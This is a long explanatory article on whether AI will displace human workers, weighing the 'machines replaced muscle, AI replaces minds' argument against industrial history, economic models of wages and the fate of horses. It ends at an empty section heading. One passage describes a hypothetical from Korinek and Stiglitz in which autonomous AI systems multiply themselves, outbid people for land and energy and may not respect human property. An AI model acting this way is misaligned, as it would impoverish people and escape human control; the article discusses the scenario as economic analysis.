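# "Machines replaced muscle, AI replaces minds": an argument about the future of work

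## What does the argument say, and does it fit the Industrial Revolution?

Since the 1940s, writers on automation have compared thinking machines with the machines of the Industrial Revolution, the shift to factories and steam power that began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century. The comparison is usually meant to reassure, since steam engines, tractors and assembly lines took over enormous amounts of work, yet two centuries later most adults still have jobs, at far higher pay. Some people draw the opposite lesson. They argue that workers have only muscle and mind to offer an employer, and that they got through industrialization because machines competed only with muscle, whereas artificial intelligence (AI) competes with the mind.

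Laid out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Earlier machines replaced physical strength.
2. The workers they displaced recovered, in time, by moving to work that needed minds.
3. AI replaces minds.
4. No third kind of work remains that could employ people on the same scale.

If all four claims hold, the recovery of labor markets after industrialization is no evidence that they will recover again. The claims about strength and about recovery are historical and can be checked, but the rest of the argument is mostly forecast.

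Economists who study automation divide jobs into tasks. A paralegal's tasks include searching case law, drafting letters, calling clients and chasing signatures. Machines take over tasks more often than whole jobs, so Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests that AI may take over many tasks without eliminating the jobs. A machine is a substitute for a worker if it lowers demand for that worker's labor, and a complement if it raises that demand. A self-checkout till, for example, is a substitute for cashiers and a complement to the technicians who repair it. Proponents believe that the steam engine was a substitute for muscle and a complement to nearly every other human ability, and that AI will be a substitute for those other abilities.

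The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reconstructed the alarmed position from three premises: within about a decade AI will be able to complete most tasks in most white-collar professions, employers will adopt it quickly and lay people off, and new jobs will not make up the loss. The four steps leave out quick adoption and should probably include it. A machine displaces workers only once employers adopt it, and slow adoption gives those workers time to retrain or retire and gives newcomers time to choose another trade.

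Many economists answer arguments of this kind by citing the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so that every automated job is a job lost for good. The reply is sound against a crude version of the argument, because when a machine makes something cheaper, buyers spend the savings on other things, which somebody has to make. But none of the argument's four steps requires a fixed amount of work. A proponent can grant that AI will make people richer, that they will want more of everything, and that the amount of work will grow without limit. The disagreement is over who will do the new work. If machines can do it as cheaply as they do the old work, the new spending raises demand for machines. Pointing out the fallacy doesn't settle whether people would still find paid work in such an economy, or at what wage.

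### Where the argument comes from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made most of this argument in *Cybernetics* (1948). He described the first industrial revolution as "the devaluation of the human arm by the competition of machinery". No American pick-and-shovel laborer, he observed, could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He expected computing machines to devalue the brain in the same way, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Skilled scientists and administrators might survive this, as skilled carpenters and dressmakers had survived the first revolution, but the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". Wiener warned officials of the CIO, then one of the two big American union federations. They listened with sympathy, but by his account the warning went no further.

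Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, both of MIT, revived the comparison in *The Second Machine Age* (2014). In a passage carried by Policy Options, they wrote that computers are doing for mental power "what the steam engine and its descendants did for muscle power". One reading is that computers might multiply people's brain power, as steam multiplied the muscle power they could command, and the passage continues optimistically. The two were less optimistic on the Boston radio station WBUR (2014), where they said that machines of the first age complemented people, while today's can more often substitute for them. Brynjolfsson added that no economic law guarantees everyone a gain from technology, and that even a majority could end up worse off.

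The educational YouTuber CGP Grey dropped the hopeful reading in *Humans Need Not Apply* (2014). He argued that "mechanical muscles" had eliminated most demand for human muscle and for horses, and that "mechanical minds" would do the same to human brainwork. He also gave evidence for the fourth step, which most versions merely assert. In a list of American occupations ordered by number of workers, he found that nearly all had existed in some form a century earlier. The first new one, computer programmer, was thirty-third. On this view, new kinds of work have never employed very many people.

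At the end of December 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told CNN that the Industrial Revolution "made human strength more or less irrelevant" and that AI would now do the same to intelligence. eWeek's *A Stark Warning* quoted his remarks. Martin Ford, a longtime writer on automation, argued in In These Times' *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs* in August 2026 that AI and robotics are "destined to displace human labor" and that a new social contract will become inevitable. As evidence that people are trying to replace human labor, he pointed to Mechanize, a startup whose founders want to automate the whole economy and count the roughly $18 trillion a year that American workers earn as their potential market.

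Ford's mention of robotics matters because if AI replaces only minds, people can still sell their physical work, which a great many jobs require. According to the pseudonymous blogger Polemic Paine (2026), in *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment*, Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at the AI company Anthropic, thinks it possible that AI will equal the top human specialists in nearly all fields by about the end of 2027. How soon manual jobs follow would then depend on how fast companies can build robots. The claim that no third kind of work remains therefore depends partly on robots replacing muscle too.

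Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2017) gave a more careful history in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*. Mechanization automated much physical labor in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and information technology automated much standardized data processing in the mid to late twentieth century. Each wave left large areas of work that only humans could do. AI may be another such wave, or, if it comes close to general human intelligence, it may be the last and leave no such area. They thought the scale of the disruption would depend on its speed and on whether the technology was labor-saving or labor-augmenting, meaning whether employers would want less or more labor at a given wage. They expected AI to help workers in some jobs but, on balance, to substitute for them, and they modeled what would happen to wages in that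 case.

Their version says that each wave of automation shrinks the set of tasks machines cannot yet do, and leaves open whether any will remain. It draws no sharp line between muscle and mind, which is an advantage because such a line fits the historical record poorly.

### What the early machines replaced

The machines that first threw large numbers of people out of work replaced skill more than strength. A handloom weaver in 1800 worked at home, at a trade that took time to learn but little strength. The power loom moved that work into mills, where women and adolescents minded several looms at once, while small children in the spinning rooms tied broken threads and swept under moving machinery. The hours were brutal and most of the work was simple. The statistician G. H. Wood estimated in 1910 that Britain had about 240,000 handloom weavers in cotton in the 1820s and some 43,000 in 1850,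 and that their weekly earnings had fallen by more than half before their numbers began to drop. Many kept weaving by hand for years at starvation pay.

The framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, the original Luddites, had a slightly different grievance. They were machine operators already; the stocking frame was more than two hundred years old when they started breaking frames in 1811. What they objected to was employers who used wide frames and half-trained hands to turn out cheap stockings cut from a flat piece of cloth. Their skill lost its price while the machine stayed much the same. (Cases like this are the raw material for the theory of expertise that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson have since developed.)

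By 1830 Britain had only about 160,000 horsepower of steam in use, as much as 1,000 typical modern cars, according to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026). That was far too little to replace the physical labour of a whole nation. Steam shovels, tractors, cranes and forklifts did eventually strip human strength of nearly all its market value, but not until well into the twentieth century. "Machines replaced muscle" is therefore a fair summary of the full 150 years, but it poorly describes the decades in which the famous suffering took place.

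Machines also entered mental work long before modern AI. Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" was a job title for people who did calculations by hand. Electronic computers took over that job, then much of payroll, bookkeeping, billing and filing. They also raised fears of job losses. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) quotes the original listing for a 1978 episode of the BBC science program *Horizon* about the microprocessor. The listing warned that offices, shops and factories were changing "in a way that will cost millions of jobs". The effect on the whole economy came slowly. Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity clearly rose only in the 1990s, after firms had invested for years and, as Korinek and Stiglitz note, reorganized how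 they worked.

Routine jobs did disappear, and The Economist reports that almost all of the losses in America came during recessions, when firms had to cut back or close. Some of the people who would have held those jobs moved up into professional and managerial work, and others moved down into low-paid services. According to Quartz (2026), automation and globalization have hollowed out the middle of the labor market.

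So critics can fairly point out that machines have taken over skilled work and calculation before, and mass unemployment did not follow. Proponents can answer that the computers of 1978 could only follow instructions written out in advance, which left judgment, language and pattern recognition to people, and that AI systems have since learned to do these things. This is a good answer, but proponents who give it must drop "muscle, then minds" in favor of Korinek and Stiglitz's shrinking stock of tasks left to people.

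### How workers recovered, and when

One recovery happened in the industry that machines had disrupted first. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, traced the history of American cotton weaving in *Learning by Doing* (2015). Over the nineteenth century, machines removed 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers quadrupled between 1830 and 1900. At the start of the century, cloth cost so much that many people owned only one set of clothes, and they bought much more cloth as the price fell.

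The number of jobs in an industry equals its output multiplied by the labor needed for each unit of output. If the labor in a yard of cloth falls to a fiftieth, output has to grow more than fiftyfold before the number of weavers rises. American demand for cloth grew that fast for decades, but it stopped growing that fast once people had plenty of clothes, and from then on each improvement in the looms cut jobs. In a 2018 paper, Bessen found the same rise and fall in steel and cars. So cheaper goods preserve jobs in some industries for a while, depending on how much more people want to buy. This also requires that a person still do the last 2 percent of the work, because if the looms had run without weavers, more demand for cloth would not have created any weaving jobs.

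The rest of the recovery took place in industries that were new or had been tiny. Polemic Paine imagines asking one of the navvies who dug the railway cuttings of the 1830s what trains would do to employment. The navvy would have mentioned the coaching inns about to lose their trade, but would hardly have foreseen Thomas Cook, who ran his first railway excursion in 1841 and went on to invent the package holiday. Between 1760 and 1860 the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million to 12 million, by The Economist's figures, and unemployment generally stayed modest. Much of that increase came from population growth, but the additional people did find work.

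However, most of the new jobs in the nineteenth century were manual rather than mental, in mills, mines, railway yards, construction and domestic service. Displaced workers and their children went from one kind of manual work to another. Large-scale movement into offices and professions came in the twentieth century.

American farming shows that later movement best. About 90 percent of working Americans farmed in 1790, about 40 percent in 1900, and under 2 percent do today. The fall since 1900 is the closest recorded match to the four steps: machines took over heavy physical work, and farmers' grandchildren moved into desk jobs, by way of factories and a huge expansion of schooling. But the share fell by less than half a percentage point a year on average, so the change came through children not taking up farming, and few farmers had to switch occupations themselves.

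The Economist relies heavily on this slowness. It cites the economist Robert Gordon, who found in 2012 that since 1300 income per person in the world's leading economy had never grown faster than about 2.5 percent a year. It infers that the pace of job destruction has been limited too, and that new technology has never spread fast enough to leave large numbers of people unemployed for long. This seems right about the past, but it is reassuring only if AI spreads at the old speed, and the magazine concedes that advances in the technology could make such extrapolations obsolete.

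### Engels' pause

In 2009 the economic historian Robert Allen gave the name "Engels' pause" to a stretch of the British Industrial Revolution when output grew but wages hardly did. Friedrich Engels had described the Manchester slums of that time in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845). *The Digital Engels' Pause* (Machajewski, 2026) gives Allen's figures. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent, the real wage (adjusted for prices) rose by 12 percent, and the profit rate doubled. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent.

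Over the whole 120 years, output per worker multiplied by about 2.8 and wages nearly kept up, multiplying by about 2.5. But someone who started work in 1790 would have died before the wage gains arrived.

Whether machines were to blame is a matter of dispute, and the dispute has a simple structure. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers. If earnings and output cover the same people, then

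real wage = output per worker × labor share × (price of what the country produces ÷ price of what workers buy).

From 1780 to 1840 output per worker rose by a factor of 1.46 and the real wage by a factor of only 1.12, so the product of the other two terms must have fallen by about 23 percent. Allen attributes this to a fall in the labor share, as profits took a growing part of national income at the expense of both labor and land. The Economist attributes it to prices. War and high tariffs on imported grain made food prices climb, and sometimes soar. Wage growth looks much more respectable when wages are adjusted by the average price of British output rather than by the cost of living. The magazine adds that wages had grown no faster in the half-century before the pause, and it blames politicians, not machines.

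Both explanations could be partly true, since the equation is consistent with either. But the price explanation has an advantage, because the wars and tariffs would have made bread expensive with or without power looms. It explains less about the handloom weavers, whose pay collapsed because machine-made cloth sold for less than theirs. That collapse had little effect on the national average, which covers several million workers.

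If The Economist is right, proponents of the four steps lose their best precedent for machines enriching owners at workers' expense over two generations. Optimists lose evidence too, because the less industrial machines reduced labor's share of income, the less the later rise in wages shows about recovering from such a reduction. Nicholas Crafts, another economic historian, called the Industrial Revolution "not a template" for a technology that raises productivity while sharply cutting that share. The magazine concludes that mass unemployment from AI would be unprecedented but not impossible, and most proponents would agree.

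Allen's account of how the pause ended bears more directly on AI. It assumes that machines and workers are strong complements, as Li Jia and Zhang Dandan point out in Caixin's *恩格斯停顿会重演吗？* (2026) ("Will Engels' pause happen again?"). In Allen's account, capital was scarce early on and its owners collected most of the gains. They reinvested those gains in more machines, which needed more people to work them, so the value of an additional worker rose and wages eventually followed. Building more machines that need no workers would not raise wages in this way. AI can either assist workers or replace them, so Li and Zhang think the outcome this time depends on whether firms use it mainly to do existing tasks more cheaply or to extend what people can do and start new industries.

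## When would machines that can think lower wages?

Korinek and Stiglitz model what they call worker-replacing progress, in which firms can buy machines that replace workers outright instead of assisting them. They consider an extreme case where machines are perfect substitutes for human labor, meaning that they can replace people at the same fixed ratio in every task. This assumption grants proponents of the four steps nearly everything they ask for, so any comfort the model offers workers does not depend on machines being bad at something.

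### The short run

The model starts from one equation:

Y = F(K, H + M)

Y is output, K is capital (buildings, vehicles, ordinary equipment), H is human labor and M is machine labor. H and M are perfect substitutes because they are added together. The production function F has constant returns to scale, so doubling both capital and total labor doubles output. Markets are competitive, so the wage equals labor's marginal product, the extra output a firm gets from one more unit of labor.

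While the stock of capital stays the same, each new unit of labor has less capital to work with and adds less output than the one before. One more machine therefore lowers the wage of every human worker. It also makes capital scarcer relative to labor, so capital earns more. Korinek and Stiglitz prove that the two effects cancel. Under constant returns, payments to labor and capital exhaust output:

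(H + M) × F_L + K × F_K = F

Here F_L is the wage and F_K is the return on a unit of capital. Add a little machine labor, and output rises by F_L per unit. But the new machine earns exactly F_L for its owner, so the changes in everyone else's income must sum to zero:

(H + M) × F_LL + K × F_KL = 0

The first term is the loss to existing workers as the wage falls, and the second is the gain to owners of capital as its return rises. The owners receive what the workers lose, without having done anything to earn it.

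Suppose output is Y = K^(1/3) × (H + M)^(2/3), where K is capital, H is human labor and M is machine labor. The wage is then two-thirds of output per unit of labor. The economy starts with 100 units of capital, 100 of human labor and no machines. It then gains 100 units of machine labor, and after that its capital doubles.

| | Capital | Human + machine labor | Output | Wage | Return per unit of capital | Human share of income |
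|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 + 0 | 100 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 67% |
| Machines arrive | 100 | 100 + 100 | 159 | 0.529 | 0.529 | 33% |
| Capital catches up | 200 | 100 + 100 | 200 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 33% |

The machines raise output by 59 percent and cut the wage by 21 percent. Human workers' losses exactly match capital owners' gains only for very small additions of machine labor. With the first unit, human workers lose 0.221 in total and owners of capital gain 0.222. Over all 100 units, human workers lose 13.8 and owners of capital gain 19.6. The owners' gain is larger because later machines also lower the earnings of earlier ones.

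### When capital catches up

The last row of the table matters most because it shows that the fall in the wage can be temporary. When the return on capital jumps from 0.333 to 0.529, investors have good reason to build more. If they keep building until the return falls back to 0.333, capital will have doubled and the wage will be back at 0.667. In this case, Korinek and Stiglitz's simplest for the long run, machines that can do everything a person can do leave wages unchanged.

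Human workers' share of income still halves, from two-thirds to one-third, and it falls toward zero as machines multiply. Labor has become a reproducible factor, which firms can produce in any quantity at a cost, and the economy can keep growing just by adding machines and capital. Korinek and Stiglitz think this outcome "would not be too bad for workers" if workers care about what they can buy and not about how they compare with machine owners.

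The wait could be bad, though. They cite work by Andrew Berg and colleagues in which capital may take decades to adjust after a large labor-saving advance, which is most of a career. (Wages could also rise for a while, if investors build ahead of machines that have not yet arrived.)

The recovery also depends on the price of the machines. Investors will build both machine workers and ordinary capital only if both pay the same return on the money spent. In the last row, a unit of machine labor earns twice as much as a unit of capital, so it must cost twice as much to build. If machine labor became eight times cheaper and the price of capital stayed the same, investors would favor machine workers until there were eight units of labor for each unit of capital, and the wage would settle at half its old level. Wages are safe in the long run only if machine workers do not keep getting cheaper relative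 to the capital they work with.

### When land runs short

Korinek and Stiglitz put more weight on the scarcity of inputs that cannot be reproduced, such as land and other natural resources. As machine labor multiplies, firms compete for these inputs and drive up their price. Real wages fall, and the gains go to the owners of the scarce inputs.

Suppose the exponents in a production function are 0.1 for land, 0.3 for capital and 0.6 for labor. If capital and total labor each grow a thousandfold while land and technology stay the same, output grows only about 500-fold. Output per unit of labor halves, and so does the wage. Rent on land rises about 500-fold.

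A halving is a small drop for such a large expansion. The size of the drop depends on how much land matters, and with an exponent of a third for land, the wage would fall by nine-tenths. The result also assumes that technology stands still, since any advance that doubled output from the same inputs would cancel the halving. Korinek and Stiglitz concede that AI might loosen resource limits one after another, and note that people use only about 0.1 percent of the energy that reaches Earth from the sun. So scarcity lowers wages if machines multiply faster than technology eases the scarcity, and we cannot determine from the model which will be faster.

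Competition for land can make workers worse off even where firms hardly need land, because people need somewhere to live. If rich owners take the best places near a city's center, workers whose pay hasn't changed end up living farther out, with longer commutes.

The most extreme version drops the assumption that people own the machines. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population grows until food becomes scarce. Korinek and Stiglitz imagine AI systems that act for themselves and spend what they earn on making more AI systems. People gain at first, because AI produces so much and has little use for most of what people want. Later the AI systems bid up the price of land and energy, and people can afford less and less. The human population could then shrink without anyone starving, because couples may decide they cannot afford enough children to maintain it. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest barring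 people from selling their land and energy rights to AI, which would create a kind of human "reservation". They admit that this works only if the AI systems respect property.

### Two routes to unemployment

In the model above, wages can fall without causing unemployment, because anyone willing to accept the going wage finds work. Korinek and Stiglitz give two reasons why some of these people might not find work.

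Wages may not fall when the value of labor does. Firms often pay more than they need to because workers who feel cheated put in less effort. If machines make owners visibly richer, workers will probably regard a pay cut as unfair, so a firm may keep pay up and employ fewer people. In theory, a minimum wage can also keep pay up and reduce employment, although Korinek and Stiglitz point out that modest increases in the United States have eliminated hardly any jobs. In the worst case, the market wage is too low to live on, and employers cannot get useful work out of people at that wage.

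Machines may also destroy jobs faster than people can find or train for new ones. The example given is the Great Depression, which on this account grew out of rapid progress in farming. Food prices and farm incomes collapsed. Farmers needed money to move to the cities and learn new trades, but their land had lost its value and nobody would lend to them. Poor farmers also bought fewer manufactured goods, so city workers suffered too, and by the late 1920s the long migration from farm to city had reversed. The Second World War ended the problem because the government's war effort moved people to factory towns and trained them.

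Most economic historians put more weight on bank failures and a shrinking money supply, and Korinek and Stiglitz offer their account as "at least one interpretation". Still, their account shows how slow movement between jobs could turn a better way of growing food into a loss for nearly everyone. It also complicates the comforting version of American farming's decline, in which farmers' children chose other work.

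### Why everyone could still gain

Output rises in all these cases except the badly managed transition, so in principle the winners can compensate the losers. In the table's second row, a transfer of 13.8 from owners of capital would restore workers' old income and leave the owners 5.8 ahead. In the land example, the government could repay workers everything they lost by taking about 0.6 percent of the new rent.

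Korinek and Stiglitz argue that such taxes need not do much economic damage. A tax on income usually discourages whatever produces the income, but landowners cannot respond to a land tax by making less land. A tax on the windfall from existing buildings and equipment is harmless for the same reason, provided that tax collectors can tell old capital from new. That condition is a serious one, and investors who have seen one windfall taxed may expect the next to be taxed too, and build less.

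They also dispute the idea that compensation interferes with the market. If people could have bought insurance before knowing whether they would be workers or innovators, they would have insured against machines cutting their pay. Nobody could have sold that insurance before anyone had conceived of AI, so redistribution substitutes for the missing insurance market. Where direct transfers are impossible, they suggest rule changes such as shorter patents, so that consumers benefit sooner from cheaper production.

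Governments might not do any of this. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that nineteenth-century innovators had a selfish reason to support public schooling, because they needed educated workers, but that owners of sufficiently smart machines would have no such reason. In their view, workers who expect no compensation are rational to resist the machines, as the Luddites did.

### Three ages and a race

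Korinek has since applied these ideas to economic history. His slides *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), hosted by the Joint Vienna Institute, divide it into three ages by what was scarce. In the Malthusian age, land was the bottleneck, technology did not advance, and labor was reproducible because more food meant more people. In the industrial age, labor became the bottleneck because firms could build more machines but not more workers, and in the age of AI, labor is reproducible again.

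This history supports the pessimistic argument better than the distinction between muscle and mind does. If wages rose after industrialization because workers were scarce, it hardly matters that most of the new jobs in the nineteenth century were manual, since neither laborers nor clerks could be manufactured. A machine that ended this scarcity would remove that reason for wages to rise, whichever kind of work it did first.

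In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do every task the human brain can do. They break work into small tasks of varying complexity, and machines take over increasingly complex ones. Wages then depend on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. They find that if automation is slow enough, people always have enough to do and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can perform, and machines reach it, wages collapse.

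Wages could therefore rise for years while machines took over one task after another, then collapse when they took over the last ones. Wages can also start falling earlier if automation outpaces the growth of capital so much that labor becomes too abundant. Scarce resources can make the fall worse, but automating research may raise the returns to everything, including labor. Under this model, rising wages partway through automation offer little reassurance, because wages can rise for a long time even if they later collapse.

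### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford (2026), examines how long it will take to automate the last tasks. It also treats machines and people as perfect substitutes within any one task. But it assumes that every task is essential and that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of another, so the scarcest tasks limit output.

Economists measure how easily one thing makes up for another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Below 1, the things are complements in this sense; Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If tasks that account for a share s of the economy became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would multiply by

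(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of American output, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1 percent. Cognitive work accounts for a third, on a rough assumption, and making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth. These results depend heavily on σ. If σ were 0.75 instead, the same change in cognitive work would more than triple output. Most estimates of how easily capital replaces labor lie well below 1, which supports a low σ. So does the fall in computers' share of American business income, from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, despite the explosion in computing power. When something becomes abundant, its price falls and income moves to what is still scarce.

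That is good for workers as long as human labor is what's scarce. Jones (2026), in his slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, cites radiologists, whose numbers and pay have risen even though Hinton advised hospitals in 2016 to stop training them. Reading scans is only part of their job. Jones argues that automating three-quarters of a job's tasks can raise its pay, while automating all of them lowers it, as he expects for Uber drivers. But the calculation for cognitive work leaves out displaced office workers, who would compete for the remaining work and hold down wages there.

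Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent over the same period. If these figures are right, people did about a fifth of the tasks in 2023 and still received well over half the income, which is hard to reconcile with the simple view that each automated task brings workers closer to ruin.

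Their draft of March 2026 projects this history forward in two ways. If AI continues the past pattern, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income then becomes infinite, in theory, shortly before 2060.

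These figures are still changing. Jones and Tonetti's January draft had 19 percent where the March draft has 13, and by July the blog Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), was quoting 13 percent growth by 2040 for the fast case. The data are also uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. If its answers overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

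The weak links delay Korinek and Stiglitz's world but don't rule it out. If machines eventually do every task, capital's share of income rises to 100 percent. If people must always do even 3 percent of tasks, capital's share falls to zero, because everything else becomes practically free. In a third case, where the human tasks dwindle but never vanish, the split between capital and labor stays about where it is now. If AI follows the past pattern, growth looks the same in all three cases for the next 75 years, so we won't be able to tell from growth figures in time which path we are on.

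Bayesian Investor expects machines to take over the remaining human tasks much sooner than Jones and Tonetti do. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through the night or rewiring an old building. The blogger expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The evidence is mostly AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests, and the blogger offers little argument that this progress will extend to work like wiring a house. But the blogger is right to focus on whether the bottleneck is still human, because σ stops protecting workers once it isn't. The blogger expects the bottleneck after 2030 to be something like energy. A limited supply of energy would have the same effect as limited land in Korinek and Stiglitz's model, which is the case in which wages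 fall.

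## Could workers go the way of horses?

For most of the nineteenth century, American horses gained work from the machines that competed with them. Railroads replaced stagecoaches and the telegraph ended the Pony Express, but railroads also brought far more goods and passengers to their stations, and horses hauled them from there. The United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840, according to economist Brian Albrecht's *You are not a horse* (2026), and 21.5 million horses and mules by 1900, according to Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007).

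Cars, trucks and tractors ended the growth. The size of the peak depends on which animals are counted. The number of horses on farms peaked at 21.4 million in 1915, according to The Twentieth Century's *1938* (2013). Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001) includes mules and puts the farm peak at 26.7 million in 1918. Albrecht's figure of 27.3 million for 1920 appears to add the roughly two million animals kept elsewhere. By 1960 only about 3.1 million horses and mules were left, 88 percent fewer than in 1918. Comparing that total with the 1915 peak, which excludes mules, gives a fall nearer 85 percent.

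Horse numbers fell much faster off the farm, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. Farmers kept their horses longer because the first gasoline tractors were huge and could plow a bare field but not weed between growing rows. The Farmall, the first general-purpose tractor that could do both, came out in 1924. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that by 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still worked their animals did so on fewer than ten days a year. Meat plants took only 6 percent of the animals that disappeared from farms in 1940, but by 1956 they took nearly half, mostly for dog and cat food.

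### Leontief's comparison

Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel Prize in economics for his work on how industries supply one another, thought workers might go the way of horses. Accounts date his comparison to 1966, 1982 or 1983, but the passages people quote are from 1983. In a September 1982 essay in *Scientific American*, he made the muscle-and-mind argument, describing computers as "machines that take over the functions of the human nervous system". He compared workers to horses in a newsletter article of April 30, 1983, which the blog Conversable Economist reprints at length, and in a chapter for the National Academy of Engineering from the same year, which Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted. In the newsletter, Leontief wrote that a farmer could not put off replacing his horses with a tractor by feeding them less oats. Because "horses don't vote", he wrote, getting rid of them caused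 no political trouble.

Leontief's timing was poor. In his 1982 essay, he saw unemployment rising from one business cycle to the next, and American unemployment was above 10 percent from that September until the following June. It then fell and stayed low for long stretches, including several periods that Conversable Economist counts at 5.5 percent or lower. The blog gives Leontief more credit on inequality, which did rise.

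Forty years of failed predictions is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a forecast in 1840 that working horses would disappear would have been wrong for 75 years. Brad DeLong, in *What would "peak human" look like?* (2015), pointed out that the standard reassurance, that savings on cheaper goods create work elsewhere, applies equally well to horses. Someone could truthfully have said in 1915 that there would always be useful things for a horse to do.

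### Useful work at a useless wage

The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark observes that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that it was "so low that it did not pay for their feed".

Economists who expect people to stay employed often appeal to comparative advantage, which means being relatively better at one task than at others. A worker can be worth employing even when a machine is better at everything. Suppose a machine does a person's best task ten times as fast as the person, does every other task a hundred times as fast, and rents for $5 an hour. An hour of the person's best work saves six minutes of machine time, worth 50 cents. An hour at any other task saves 36 seconds, worth 5 cents. So it pays to hire the person for the best task at any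 wage below 50 cents. The general rule is

highest possible wage = hourly rent of the machine ÷ the machine's speed advantage at the person's best task

Comparative advantage guarantees that this number is above zero, but not that it is above the subsistence wage, the lowest wage on which a worker can live.

If the same machine rents for $500 an hour, the ceiling on the wage is $50, which is good pay. Machines rent for that much only when they are scarce and have more valuable uses. If firms can build as many as they like, the rent falls toward the cost of making and running one. A pessimist therefore has to predict machines that are cheap as well as capable, and so far computing power has been scarce. In a 2026 conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that an H100, an Nvidia chip used for AI, cost more to rent than it had three years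 earlier, even though better chips were available. An hour on the chip becomes worth more as models improve.

Fifty cents might also go a long way if AI made everything cheap. Tractors made feed cheaper for horses, since a farm horse ate the crop from about three acres a year and each team replaced left more land to grow food for people or the remaining animals. Cheaper feed did not save the horse, which still took up a lot of human time. Olmstead and Rhode cite official estimates that by 1944 tractors saved American farmers 760 million hours a year in looking after animals, nearly as much as the 940 million they saved in the fields. For people, housing is more likely to be the expense that stays high, because machines can't make land.

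Employing people might also cost firms money beyond wages. Patel expects firms to organize production around AI systems that work thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. Trammell agreed that a person doing one-tenth of such a job could reduce the speed or quality of the rest. An employer would subtract that loss from the 50 cents, and might have nothing left to offer.

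### What people have that horses lacked

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo answered Leontief in 2018 by arguing that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and complex tasks, so progress can create work for them as well as destroy it. The economist Maxwell Tabarrok extends this reply in *What About The Horses?* (2025). He says engines were a nearly perfect substitute for horses because they were about equally superior at everything horses did. AI is far better than people at some tasks and only slightly better, or worse, at others. Even workers with and without college degrees are imperfect substitutes for each other, and AI differs from people more than those workers differ from one another. People, unlike horses, can also operate new technology. Farmers still earn a living although food has become cheap, because a farmer with a tractor grows so much more of it.

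The claim about engines doesn't fit the farm record. For a long time, tractors were much better at plowing than at planting and weeding, so horses moved into the lighter work, as comparative advantage predicts. In 1956, horse-drawn machines still sowed 12 percent of the land that farmers planted with corn and cotton planters, but some 85 percent of the animals had gone by then. Imperfect substitution left some work for horses but didn't keep most of them employed. Tabarrok concedes that the price of what people make could fall faster than their output rises.

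His point about driving the tractor is stronger, but it depends on the tractor needing a driver. DeLong argues that every machine from the potter's wheel to the jet engine took over work from human muscles or fingers but still needed a human brain to steer it, which kept people valuable. Tabarrok expects people to move up a level again, with everyone running a firm staffed by AI. That would require AI that could do all the work in a firm but couldn't manage it, and he doesn't explain why its abilities would stop there.

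In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee rely less on people's skills than on other differences between people and horses. They point out that people, unlike horses, can own machines, vote and revolt. People are also customers, and one of the things they want is the company of other people.

Ownership and votes protect incomes, but not necessarily wages. Leontief had made a similar point using the example of a prosperous Iowa farm family. Over fifty years, machines had cut the family's hours of work, and perhaps its earnings from labor, but it owned the machines and lived much better. Conversable Economist adds that most of the family's neighbors had to leave farming over those years. Most workers today are more like the neighbors. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population generally owns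 about 5 percent of its wealth. They suggest sharing the returns from robots the way Alaska shares its oil money, which paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014. Voters could choose that, but Imas worries that people who cannot earn a living would then depend on whoever is in office to keep the checks coming. He thinks shares that people own outright would be harder to take away.

### Will customers keep paying for people?

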